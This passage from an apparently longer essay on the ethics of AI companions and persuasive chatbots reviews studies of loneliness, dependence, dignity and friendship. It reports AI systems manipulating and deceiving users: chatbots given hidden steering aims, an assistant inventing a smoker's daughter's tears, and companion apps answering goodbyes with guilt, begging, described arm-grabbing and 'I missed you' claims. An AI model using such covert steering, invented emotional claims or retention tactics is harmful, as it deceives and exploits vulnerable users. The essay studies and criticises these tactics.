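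### Kind aims that users don't know about

A chatbot can have a hidden aim without telling any lies. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports an experiment from March 2026 in which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships, in conversations of five to ten exchanges. Two groups talked to a chatbot with no hidden aim. The other four talked to one that the researchers had given a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial.

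The harmful aims included making users depend on the chatbot, spend money or give away private information. Each had a kind counterpart, such as encouraging users to seek support from other people, look for cheaper options or protect their privacy. Half of the chatbots had personal information about the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a statement related to the chatbot's aim.

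| Hidden aim | Shift towards the aim, without personal information | Shift towards the aim, with personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Kind | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |
| None | 3.5 points | −0.5 points |

The shifts for kind aims were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and personal information made no significant difference. For the groups with no hidden aim, the figures measure how far beliefs moved when the chatbot gave advice.

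The experiment doesn't show that kind hidden aims are ineffective and therefore harmless. The researchers suggest that people may already have agreed with the kind statements, which left less room for change. Few people need persuading that rest is good for them. A fairer test would give the chatbot a kind aim that the user resists, such as getting an addicted smoker to quit. The experiment also covered only one conversation per person and measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether anyone ended up better off.

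In an experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The secretly persuasive chatbot argued only when the subject came up naturally, so the difference may have more to do with how much argument people heard than with secrecy.

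Still, these results weaken the case for keeping kind aims secret. A consequentialist who sees no measurable gain from a hidden aim has no benefit to weigh against the trust lost when users discover it. Kantians can point out that many of these aims could be pursued openly. An assistant could tell a lonely user at the start that it will encourage her to see her friends, and she would probably not mind. The influence itself may then be unobjectionable, and the company can end the secrecy by adding a sentence that discloses the aim. On Tollefsen's view, keeping quiet about the aim need not be a lie. But if the user asks whether the assistant is steering her towards anything and it says no, then it or its developers have lied.

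Disclosure also protects people whom a well-meant aim doesn't suit. According to the paper, steering a user away from a considered personal choice may benefit the population and still be paternalistic towards that user. Suppose a man has decided to work long hours for a year to pay off his debts, and his assistant has a hidden aim of promoting rest. He keeps getting advice that undermines his plan and doesn't know why. If he knew about the aim, he could explain his reasons or switch that aim off.

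### When the user asks for pressure

Suppose Daniel, who is trying to give up smoking, tells a coaching app to make him feel guilty whenever he wants a cigarette. He is binding himself, which means arranging now to be restrained later because he expects to choose badly. In the best-known example, from Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be released.

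Daniel's advance consent changes the moral position considerably, and it means the app isn't being paternalistic. He could have refused the pressure simply by not requesting it, which satisfies O'Neill's condition. Kleingeld's condition also requires that the app would have left him alone if he hadn't asked, so the setting should be off until he turns it on.

The natural law objection to pressure is weaker here, because Daniel already judges that he should quit, and the pressure helps him act on that judgment. Consequentialists can add that the app is more likely to be right about what is good for him, because he has told it.

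Daniel's request to be made to feel guilty is vague, however. It clearly covers reminding him, when he is about to light up, that his daughter asked him to stop, but it's unclear whether it covers falsely telling him that she cries about it every night. The app should therefore ask before it invents anything. He might say yes, since people accept deception in general terms, as when they tell friends they would love a surprise party one day. He would then have agreed to a type of lie without knowing which statements were lies, which is the kind of consent the Retraction Watch reader had in mind for Reddit.

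Under that agreement, Daniel can no longer rely on what the app says about his daughter. She has also not agreed to let it make up her feelings. Natural law theorists could accept the stories only if he treats them as a performance, but then the stories may no longer make him feel guilty. The app could at least promise never to invent medical facts, so that he knows its medical claims are not part of the fiction.

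He also needs to know how the company profits from the setting and how long it will last. If there is evidence that guilt doesn't work, or makes some people miserable, he should hear that too. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, appeals to guilt were associated with less persuasion on public policy. His consent covers only what he asked for, so permission to make him feel guilty about smoking doesn't allow the app to make him feel guilty about cancelling his subscription.

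The hardest question is what the app should do when Daniel changes his mind. One night, after a row at work, he wants a cigarette and tells the app to stop. There is a case for ignoring him, as Ulysses's crew did when he ordered them to untie him from the mast. Daniel set up the app for evenings like this, and it is little use if a craving can cancel the arrangement.

But the Sirens' song overpowered Ulysses's judgement, and obeying him would have killed him. Daniel is a competent adult who wants to do something legal, and one more cigarette is unlikely to kill him. He may also have a new reason. Perhaps his doctor has suggested a different way of quitting, or the guilt is making him ill. The app can't reliably distinguish a good reason from a craving, and it would be pressuring someone who is now saying no. His earlier consent allowed the app to start, but it is a weak reason to continue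 over his objection.

A sensible design would treat stopping the messages and ending the arrangement as separate decisions. When Daniel says stop, the app stops messaging him at once and doesn't argue. The arrangement ends only if he confirms the next morning, a delay he chose when he set it up. One bad evening then can't undo the whole plan, and the app never pressures him while he is saying no. If he wants something stricter, he could give a friend £200 to keep if he smokes, which would make smoking more expensive without interfering with how he thinks about it.

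The smoker whose assistant lied to her had made no such arrangement. The developers might reply that she would have agreed to their method if they had asked. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted, but she was awake and in the middle of a conversation, so the assistant could have asked her. She might well have welcomed reminders of what her daughter had actually said but refused the inventions.

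## Do AI companions make their users better off?

The widower's mood improved over a few weeks of talking to his companion. In studies of real people, the results depend heavily on how long researchers followed participants and what they compared the companion with. Studies lasting minutes or days tend to find that companions relieve loneliness. Most trials that run for several weeks find no lasting benefit and little direct harm.

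### How many people use them

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8 per cent who did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. They used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for this far more often than apps designed for companionship.

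Estimates of how many young Americans use AI for companionship or support depend on what surveys ask. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion, more than half of them at least a few times a month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that 12 per cent of teenagers and just over 20 per cent of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Someone who chats with a fictional character for fun may count in the first survey but not in the second.

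### Relief in the short term

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence of a benefit. In one experiment, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In another, 314 people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a companion built on GPT-4, and the conversations made them less lonely. The researchers attribute the benefit to the companion making people feel heard.

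Some users report much larger benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, discusses a survey of students who used the companion app Replika. Some said it had helped them with suicidal thoughts. About 90 per cent of the students were lonely, a far higher share than in similar groups. Their reports matter because a few saved lives could easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of contented people. But the survey had no comparison group, so nobody can tell what would have happened to these students without the app.

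### Trials lasting several weeks

People who choose to use an AI companion differ from people who don't. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random to use one or not, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the companion.

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, ran a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence daily diary entry. Sam did no better than the diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9 per cent, as 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports. This was a demanding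 comparison for Sam, since a fellow student might become a friend on campus.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days on either Replika or word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The Replika users ended up no less lonely than the game players, and their social health, which includes a sense of belonging, was no better or worse. With fewer than 80 people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

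One trial did find a benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellness app with a conversational AI, over a university semester. Participants given the app had to use it twice a week, and on average used it on 3.5 days a week. Loneliness fell in the groups with and without the app, but significantly more steeply in the group with it. Users also had more positive feelings, though not fewer negative ones. Flourish is marketed as a wellness aid rather than a friend or lover, so the result may be better evidence of what a companion could do than of what the popular apps do.

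Two larger trials compared different kinds of chatbot. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a joint study by MIT and OpenAI that followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether each person used text or voice and whether they discussed personal subjects. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

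Kirk and colleagues varied how much an AI encouraged users to form a relationship with it. They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

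People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more immediately after each conversation, but that advantage faded too. Users of the warm versions became more attached, however. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

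None of this improved their mental health or social lives. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and connection to others). They measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. A gain of 0.1 SD would move an average person ahead of about 4 per cent of the population. The warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 SD compared with the cold ones (margin of error ±0.05), and the estimate for social health was nearly as close to zero. The trial therefore rules out all but very small average effects of warmth.

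Kirk and colleagues' main study provides less evidence about whether talking to any AI is better than not talking to one. As a rough check, they recruited another 1,506 people who had a single conversation and then came back a month later. Those who had discussed emotional subjects with an AI all month had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who had discussed British politics had slightly better emotional health. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others. Still, a month of confiding in an AI does not seem to have improved people's emotional health much.

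The participants came from the general population, and people who aren't lonely have little room to become less lonely. The widower may have more to gain. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* reports that about a quarter of older people worldwide are socially isolated, but none of these trials focused on people like him.

### Heavy use and loneliness

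In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, even though the assigned conditions made no difference. Loneliness can lead people to use chatbots more, so such findings don't establish that chatbots make people lonely, although reports often present them as evidence of that. The widower became lonely and turned to the app because his wife died. In a survey, he would be a heavy user who is lonelier than most people, even if his companion were helping him. The survey couldn't show that he would have been lonelier without the app.

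Following people over time helps a little in working out whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. The order thus depends on the measure used. Something else, such as a divorce, could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

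Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing. This fits the displacement hypothesis, that time with a companion replaces time with friends. But the estimated loss of wellbeing from displacement was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also measured current chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so they could not tell whether people saw less of their friends because they used chatbots, or used chatbots because, for example, their friends had moved away.

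An experiment that took AI away gives better evidence of displacement. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for only a day. The two-week group saw more people in person than the one-day group (by 0.18 SD) and became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 SD), but their general wellbeing did not change. The difference in loneliness persisted among those who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI.

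These people mostly used ChatGPT for work and information, and only about 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result may not apply to AI companions. A companion might displace more human contact than ChatGPT does because it offers company, or less because many of its users already have little.

AI can also make people less satisfied with the time they spend with others, without reducing that time. Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people into four groups. For three weeks, one group discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic AI, which agreed with whatever they said, and another did so with a neutral AI. The first group spent as much time with other people as the second, but rated their satisfaction with that time lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as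 by the people in their lives, and this seemed to explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without knowing which was which, and 55 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. If these findings are right, letting users choose their AI will not protect them from this loss of satisfaction.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, is similarly cautious. It describes dependence and displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the population as a whole.

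### Saying goodbye

Companies that earn their money from subscriptions and advertising have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when users try to leave. The study first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. Between 11 and 24 per cent of conversations in three collections contained a farewell, and the share was above half among some of the longest.

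The researchers then audited six popular apps, testing 200 goodbyes on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified each reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used some form of emotional manipulation. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which reduced loneliness in the university trial, gave no manipulative replies.

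The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Most of the rest hinted at something worth staying for or described holding the user back by force.

These replies closely resemble those of the invented app that told its users it had been worried sick. The audit doesn't show whether anyone at the companies planned them. On three of the apps, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and their creators may have meant some of them to be possessive. A user who chooses a jealous character has arguably asked for a possessive reply when they try to leave. But the replies came after only four exchanges, so users can receive them without having a long or intense relationship with a companion.

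Three randomised experiments tested the effects of such replies. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Each received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the third, 1,137 Americans read one of these replies in an imaginary conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of these two experiments.

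| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving, in seconds | Average number of further messages | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
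| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the difference. People who were told there was one more thing stayed out of curiosity. After the other replies, many of the extra messages came from angry people telling the chatbot off.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one participant who suggested talking again after eight that evening, just after their companion had described seizing them by the arm.

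In the middle experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint of one more thing worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It made people more curious but no happier to continue. In the last experiment, people saw the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet they were no more inclined to give up the app, warn others about it or think that its maker deserved to be sued. Begging and grabbing drew worse reactions on all of these measures. Market pressure might therefore discourage begging and grabbing, but it gives companies little reason to drop the hint, which works best.

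The measured harm to users is small. The most effective reply kept them in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds. Guilt may work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year than on someone who met Jessie 15 minutes ago, but no experiment here tested that. The experiments do show that the replies delay people who have just said they want to leave, without giving them anything they enjoy more. Whether this delay wrongs users, even if it barely harms them, is a separate question.

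### Dependence and loss

Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependence by comparing how much each person liked the AI with how sad they were to stop using it. Over the month, 23 per cent came to like it less while becoming sadder about stopping. The warm versions led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional subjects. The pattern is an early warning sign and falls well short of addiction, which involves carrying on despite serious harm.

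Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while people found the warmest one off-putting. In tests of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, each year's models were warmer than the previous year's, and typical recent ones were approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

Users who become attached to an AI companion can be hurt by the company's product decisions. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023, users reported reactions that resembled grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Human friends also change or leave, but a business decision can change a companion overnight for thousands of people at once. The grief is ambiguous evidence about welfare, because it was a real harm but also suggests that the companion had been giving people something they valued. A regulator who orders a change to protect users could cause the same distress.

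### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of young people. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI in Florida, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became dependent on a Character.AI chatbot and that the product's design contributed to his suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. In 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

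A lawsuit can reveal in detail what a chatbot wrote to one person, but not how often such conversations happen or what the person would have done otherwise. The trials can't establish these things either. Kirk and colleagues studied about 2,000 adults and monitored them for their safety, so their study would almost certainly have missed a harm that affects one unsupervised teenager in 100,000. The average effect could be near zero even if AI companions led to a few deaths, or to a few rescues like those that students using Replika described.

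### What the scales leave out

Even if a better trial showed that AI companions lower widowers' loneliness scores, the scores would not show whether a widower had made a friend or misunderstood what a program is. People taking the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which Guingrich and Graziano used, rate how often they feel that "I am no longer close to anyone". A widower's score will improve if he comes to think of his companion as someone he is close to, just as it would if he made a friend at the bowls club.

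Asking people whether a companion has helped them has a similar weakness. In the Replika trial, the more humanlike people thought the chatbot was, the more they believed it had improved their relationships with friends and family, with a strong correlation of 0.71 by the last day. Yet people who saw it as more humanlike did not score better on social health. The social health scale may have missed a real benefit, or these people may have imagined one.

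Kirk and colleagues asked participants what they believed about AI. After a month with a warm version, people were 14 points closer on a 100-point scale to seeing their AI as a friend rather than a tool. They were also 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, though most still thought they were not. The researchers had adjusted these versions to express emotions and claim experiences, so such statements were not evidence that the AI had either. An objective list theorist could therefore count the change in belief as a loss, even though no loss appeared in people's scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness.

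## Can a companion that helps its user still fail to respect them?

Suppose the companion makes the widower happier. A year after he started using it, he sleeps better, still plays bowls with his friends every week and can easily afford the subscription. The trials give little reason to expect this for the average user, but it could be true of him. He knows he is talking to a program, but it tells him it missed him whenever he has been away. A hedonist would have no objection. Anyone who objects has to find something wrong with the relationship itself, or with what the company does to keep it going.

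### Respecting oneself

One objection concerns how he treats himself, and van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, develop it in detail. They start from a "second-personal" account of dignity, an idea that owes much to the philosopher Stephen Darwall. On this account, having dignity means having the standing to make claims on other people and hold them to account, as they can with you. If someone treads on your foot, you can tell them to move, and they owe you an apology. The argument then goes roughly like this:

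1. This kind of respect is reciprocal. It makes sense only between beings who can recognise each other's claims.
2. A chatbot imitates the language of such a being but lacks the moral and rational capacities.
3. People often behave towards chatbots as if they had those capacities, and companies design chatbots to encourage this.
4. Someone who does so grants authority to a thing that has none and cannot return the respect, which lowers their own standing.
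5. People have a duty to respect their own dignity, so they wrong themselves, though in a subtle way.

In one of the paper's cases, a horse becomes a senator. Senators who addressed it as a colleague would demean themselves, however well the horse behaved. On this view, whether a companion benefits its user is a separate question from whether the relationship is demeaning, so the widower's good mood doesn't answer the objection.

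The argument is probably weakest where it moves from behaving *as if* a chatbot could respect you to actually granting it authority. A father playing with his daughter can ask her teddy bear whether it takes sugar without lowering himself to its level. The senators' case is different because a senator has real power, so giving a horse a vote is no longer make-believe. Van der Rijt and colleagues concede that many users are engaged in make-believe, so their criticism seems not to apply to many people.

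Interviews suggest that users vary. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), about half of the interviewees resisted crediting chatbots with "genuine" feelings or social capacities, even though they reported strong bonds. Some described the relationship as one-sided and there for their own benefit, which doesn't sound like deference. But people in the study's survey did tend to credit chatbots with moral agency, which is closer to what the argument assumes. The argument would fit the widower if he felt he had to justify his weekends away to the companion or asked its permission to visit his sister, but it hardly fits if he says good night to it as other people do to a cat.

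*Missing the human in AI* (Monti, Grünloh and Worthington, 2026) argues that care grows out of a vulnerability that both sides share. A companion invites its user to pour out his needs to a partner that has none, which the paper calls a subtle form of dehumanisation. Yet people confide in diaries, and widowers talk to their wives' gravestones, without anyone thinking it degrades them. Unlike a diary, a companion claims to care, so the problem seems to be deception more than one-sidedness.

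### Whether he has gained a friend

People who deny that an AI can be a friend usually point out that it doesn't care about you. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) agree, but in *With Friends Like These* they argue that you also can't be a friend to it. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, and that makes sense only if the other party has a good of its own. Clean oil is good for a car only because people want cars to run, whereas health is good for a camel whatever people want from camels. An AI companion is like the car, because what counts as its working well depends entirely on human purposes. The widower could be friends with a dog, because a dog has a good of its own.

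The user might reply that he cares about the character he talks to, not the software. To distinguish the character's good from the software's, Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays someone in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a fault made it cheerful, the character would be doing better even though the product was broken. But they answer the user that the character is also a tool, because its makers shaped it to serve users' needs.

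That answer is weaker than it seems, because being made for a purpose doesn't rule out having a good of one's own. People also breed dogs to be gentle companions, and Lott and Hasselberger accept that such dogs are living beings and not mere tools. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that organisms have a good of their own and existing AI systems do not. If some future system had interests, for instance because it could suffer, the argument would no longer apply to it.

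For now, suppose they are right. The widower then misses the pleasure of seeing a friend do well and of having helped. He also misses the demands that friends make on his patience and generosity, which might have made him a better man. Symons and Sanwoolu, in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, describe a further loss that would remain even if AI left everyone healthy and satisfied. Close relationships carry special obligations between particular people, and human attention is scarce. They discuss the film *Her*, in which a man discovers that the AI he loves is talking to thousands of others at once. A friend from the bowls club who spends Tuesday evening with the widower gives up some other way of spending it, whereas the companion gives up nothing to talk to him.

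These are losses only by comparison. Some critics call AI friendship counterfeit, but counterfeit money does harm when someone mistakes it for real money or trades real money for it. The widower hasn't mistaken his companion for a friend or given up his friends for it. Symons and Sanwoolu accept that someone with nobody to talk to may well be better off with a companion. Lott and Hasselberger don't blame users either, but they worry that an always-available "friend-tool" teaches people to expect relationships to revolve around themselves. That is a prediction about the tool's effects, and it may not be true of the widower.

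Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, see no objection in principle to friendship with an AI. They require only that most of the interactions are rewarding and that each side has positive intentions towards the other, neither of which requires feelings. People with depersonalisation disorder may be unable to feel affection, yet they understand what their friends are worth and act accordingly. A stoical friend may help a grieving man more than one who bursts into tears. An AI could therefore qualify as a friend if its makers gave it the user's wellbeing as a goal.

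Munn and Weijers respond to the objection that people and AIs are too unequal to be friends by arguing that friendships between people with and without cognitive disabilities are also unequal, but still real. But both people in those friendships have a good of their own, so this doesn't answer Lott and Hasselberger's argument. Munn and Weijers also cite people who felt bad about resetting a Replika because of what it would do to the chatbot, as evidence that users wish their chatbots well. Lott and Hasselberger would say these people were confused about what a Replika is.

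Commercial companions may fail even the more lenient definition. Munn and Weijers deny that a con artist who befriends his victim is a friend, even if he feels guilty, because his intentions are bad. A program that a company has trained to maximise time in the app doesn't aim at the user's good, however warmly it writes. Munn and Weijers also take years of paid subscriptions as a sign that users find the conversations rewarding, but the study of goodbyes found that companions can keep people engaged without pleasing them. So even on the view most favourable to AI friendship, whether the widower has a friend depends on what the company trained the program to do.

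A user who regards his AI companion as an entertaining program can accept everything Lott and Hasselberger say and go on using it. The friendship argument counts against a company that markets the program to him as a friend, but it gives little reason to think he is being disrespected if nobody has told him it is one.

### "I missed you"

The companion, however, keeps telling him something very like that. He doesn't believe that a woman was pining for him over the weekend, but he may half believe that the program has feelings, or at least that something in it noticed he was gone. An ordinary chatbot does nothing about an absent user unless the app has scheduled a message, so the belief that it noticed would usually be false. People disagree about whether a program could have feelings, but the company has no good grounds for telling him that this one does, just as the smoker's assistant had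 no grounds for its story about her daughter.

Knowing that a companion is software does not always stop people from believing there is a mind behind its words. The consumer group Public Citizen warned in 2023 that even clearly labelled systems can give people that impression. Monti and two colleagues, who all understood how language models work, each used Replika for about two weeks in 2023. When one of the chatbots enthusiastically endorsed some dangerous ideas, the researcher testing it still wondered for a moment whether it was being sarcastic. The shift in beliefs about AI consciousness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues is consistent with this.

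Users like the widower might instead be enjoying a story. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) treats chatbots as fictional characters, building on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe. A film about deadly snakes can frighten someone who knows there are no snakes in the cinema. Similarly, a woman who had ChatGPT play her boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". If the widower is playing this kind of game, "I missed you" is a character's line and deceives him no more than an actor does.

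But Voinea and colleagues also call this fiction "leaky". Unlike a novel, which has chapters and an ending, a companion writes in a window that looks just like the one its user has for his sister's messages, and it remembers his real life and comments on it. Their example is a chatbot that tells a user "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". Between people, such a remark calls for something in return, and a user can be expected to write more often.

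This suggests that the purpose of the sentence matters more than whether it is literally true. When the widower opens the app and the companion says it missed him, the line is part of a conversation he chose to start. A notification that the companion is missing him, sent while he is at dinner with his sister, is meant to get him to do something outside the story. Nobody watching Hamlet has to leave the theatre and do something for him. A company that uses the character's feelings to bring customers back can't excuse itself by calling those feelings fiction, because the visits and the subscription are real.

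The widower is somewhere between being deceived and playing make-believe, since he has never thought hard about whether a program can miss anyone. To find out where he stands, the company could ask him at the start whether he wants a character with feelings of its own, and have the program drop the character whenever he sincerely asks if it missed him. If the program still insisted that it had missed him, Tollefsen and O'Neill would both have a clear case against the company. If it gave him a straight answer and he wanted the character back, their objection would largely disappear.

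### What the company can change

Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that something is wrong even if nobody has a false belief. The widower's relationship involves him, the companion, and the company, which has the power but is outside the conversation. The company can rewrite the companion's personality overnight. If a friend turned cold, the widower could ask the friend why, but he can't hold anyone to account by talking to the companion, because it didn't make the decision.

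Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, where Cyrano supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and speaking to him wouldn't reach Cyrano. In Lange's view, a company does a pro tanto wrong if it leads people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship while keeping this power for itself. Telling them the companion is an AI doesn't cancel those expectations, because the design still produces them.

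The argument rests on the principle that encouraging someone to rely on you can create obligations even without a promise. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't disregard that trust because she never formally promised anything, and neither can a firm that scripted everything she did. The argument is persuasive, and it explains why Replika users spoke of betrayal when an update changed their companions. It supports duties such as giving users notice of changes and being honest about how long the service might last.

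Lange goes further and thinks that something objectionable would remain even if a company met all such duties. That is harder to accept when the user understands the terms. People grow deeply attached to rented houses, and the usual response is to require a notice period rather than to conclude that landlords wrong their tenants by offering them homes. Unlike a house, a companion can tell its user that it will always be there. The company hasn't made that promise, and it could simply train the companion not to make it.

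### An informed adult's choice

Suppose the widower has heard all these arguments and still wants to keep his companion, longing and all. Stopping him would mean overruling a competent adult about how he spends his evenings at home. Someone who objects to manipulation because it fails to respect people's capacity to run their own lives should find that uncomfortable.

Others have more at stake than he does. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes people cut off from romance by trauma, social anxiety or isolation, to whom an AI partner may offer support they could not otherwise get. Munn and Weijers mention people who are housebound or badly disfigured. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, adds that some users can tell a companion things they would be ashamed to tell a person, or try out a side of themselves they have kept hidden.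 She also notes that many already face stigma for having such a relationship. By banning companions as degrading, a government would officially label these people's lives undignified.

The self-respect argument doesn't justify such a law even if it is sound. It would give the widower a reason to change his habits, but it isn't obvious that the state may enforce a duty he owes to himself. People also demean themselves by grovelling to their bosses, and nobody proposes to prohibit that. The argument is stronger when applied to other people's decisions. If his bank or his doctor would deal with him only through a chatbot that he had to treat as a person, he would have had no say in that decision.

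As with Daniel and his coaching app, the user's choice covers only what he agreed to, which may not include endearments selected because they bring customers back. To make an informed choice, he would need to know how the company earns its money and uses what he confides, that it can change or close the service, and that trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. Few people will read all that on a sign-up screen, but he could learn the most important part from a single sentence at the right moment, such as just before the app sends a message to draw him back.

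A harder problem is that the companion may change the standards the widower judges it by, as the career assistant might change the nurse's. Monti and colleagues borrow the idea of adaptive preferences from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that people with poor options often learn to be content with them. After years with a companion that is never tired or cross, he might sincerely prefer the app to his sister's company. But this reasoning can discredit almost any preference, so whoever uses it should have to show that the person's options were poor or that the product shaped the preference. There is little evidence of either in the case of the widower, who plays bowls every week.

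An old man whose local council has stopped paying for visitors and given him a companion app instead may accept it cheerfully, because the alternative is silence. Lott and Hasselberger suggest that treating people's loneliness with AI companions may disrespect their capacity to love and care for others, because a companion does not need their care. In this case, the man's complaint is against the council, for deciding that a man in his position needs only to be kept company. He can object to that decision and still enjoy the app.

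### Children, grief and dementia

Overruling an adult's choices about their own life usually insults them, but parents do not insult a seven-year-old by choosing for her. The main dignity-based argument against restricting companions is therefore much weaker for young children, and grows stronger as they get older. Voinea and colleagues list children and teenagers among those most likely to confuse a companion's fiction with real life. Children's games of make-believe, on which Walton modelled his theory, may not prepare them for companions, because a companion's replies come from a company's training rather than from the child, who decides what her doll says.

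In *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions*, Baggot (2025) writes from a Catholic perspective and proposes that systems for minors should not hint at a personal history, express feelings for the user or invite romance. He argues that a system can give children useful information in an engaging way without doing any of this. The proposal takes away very little that a child could claim a right to, and it still allows tutoring and storytelling programs.

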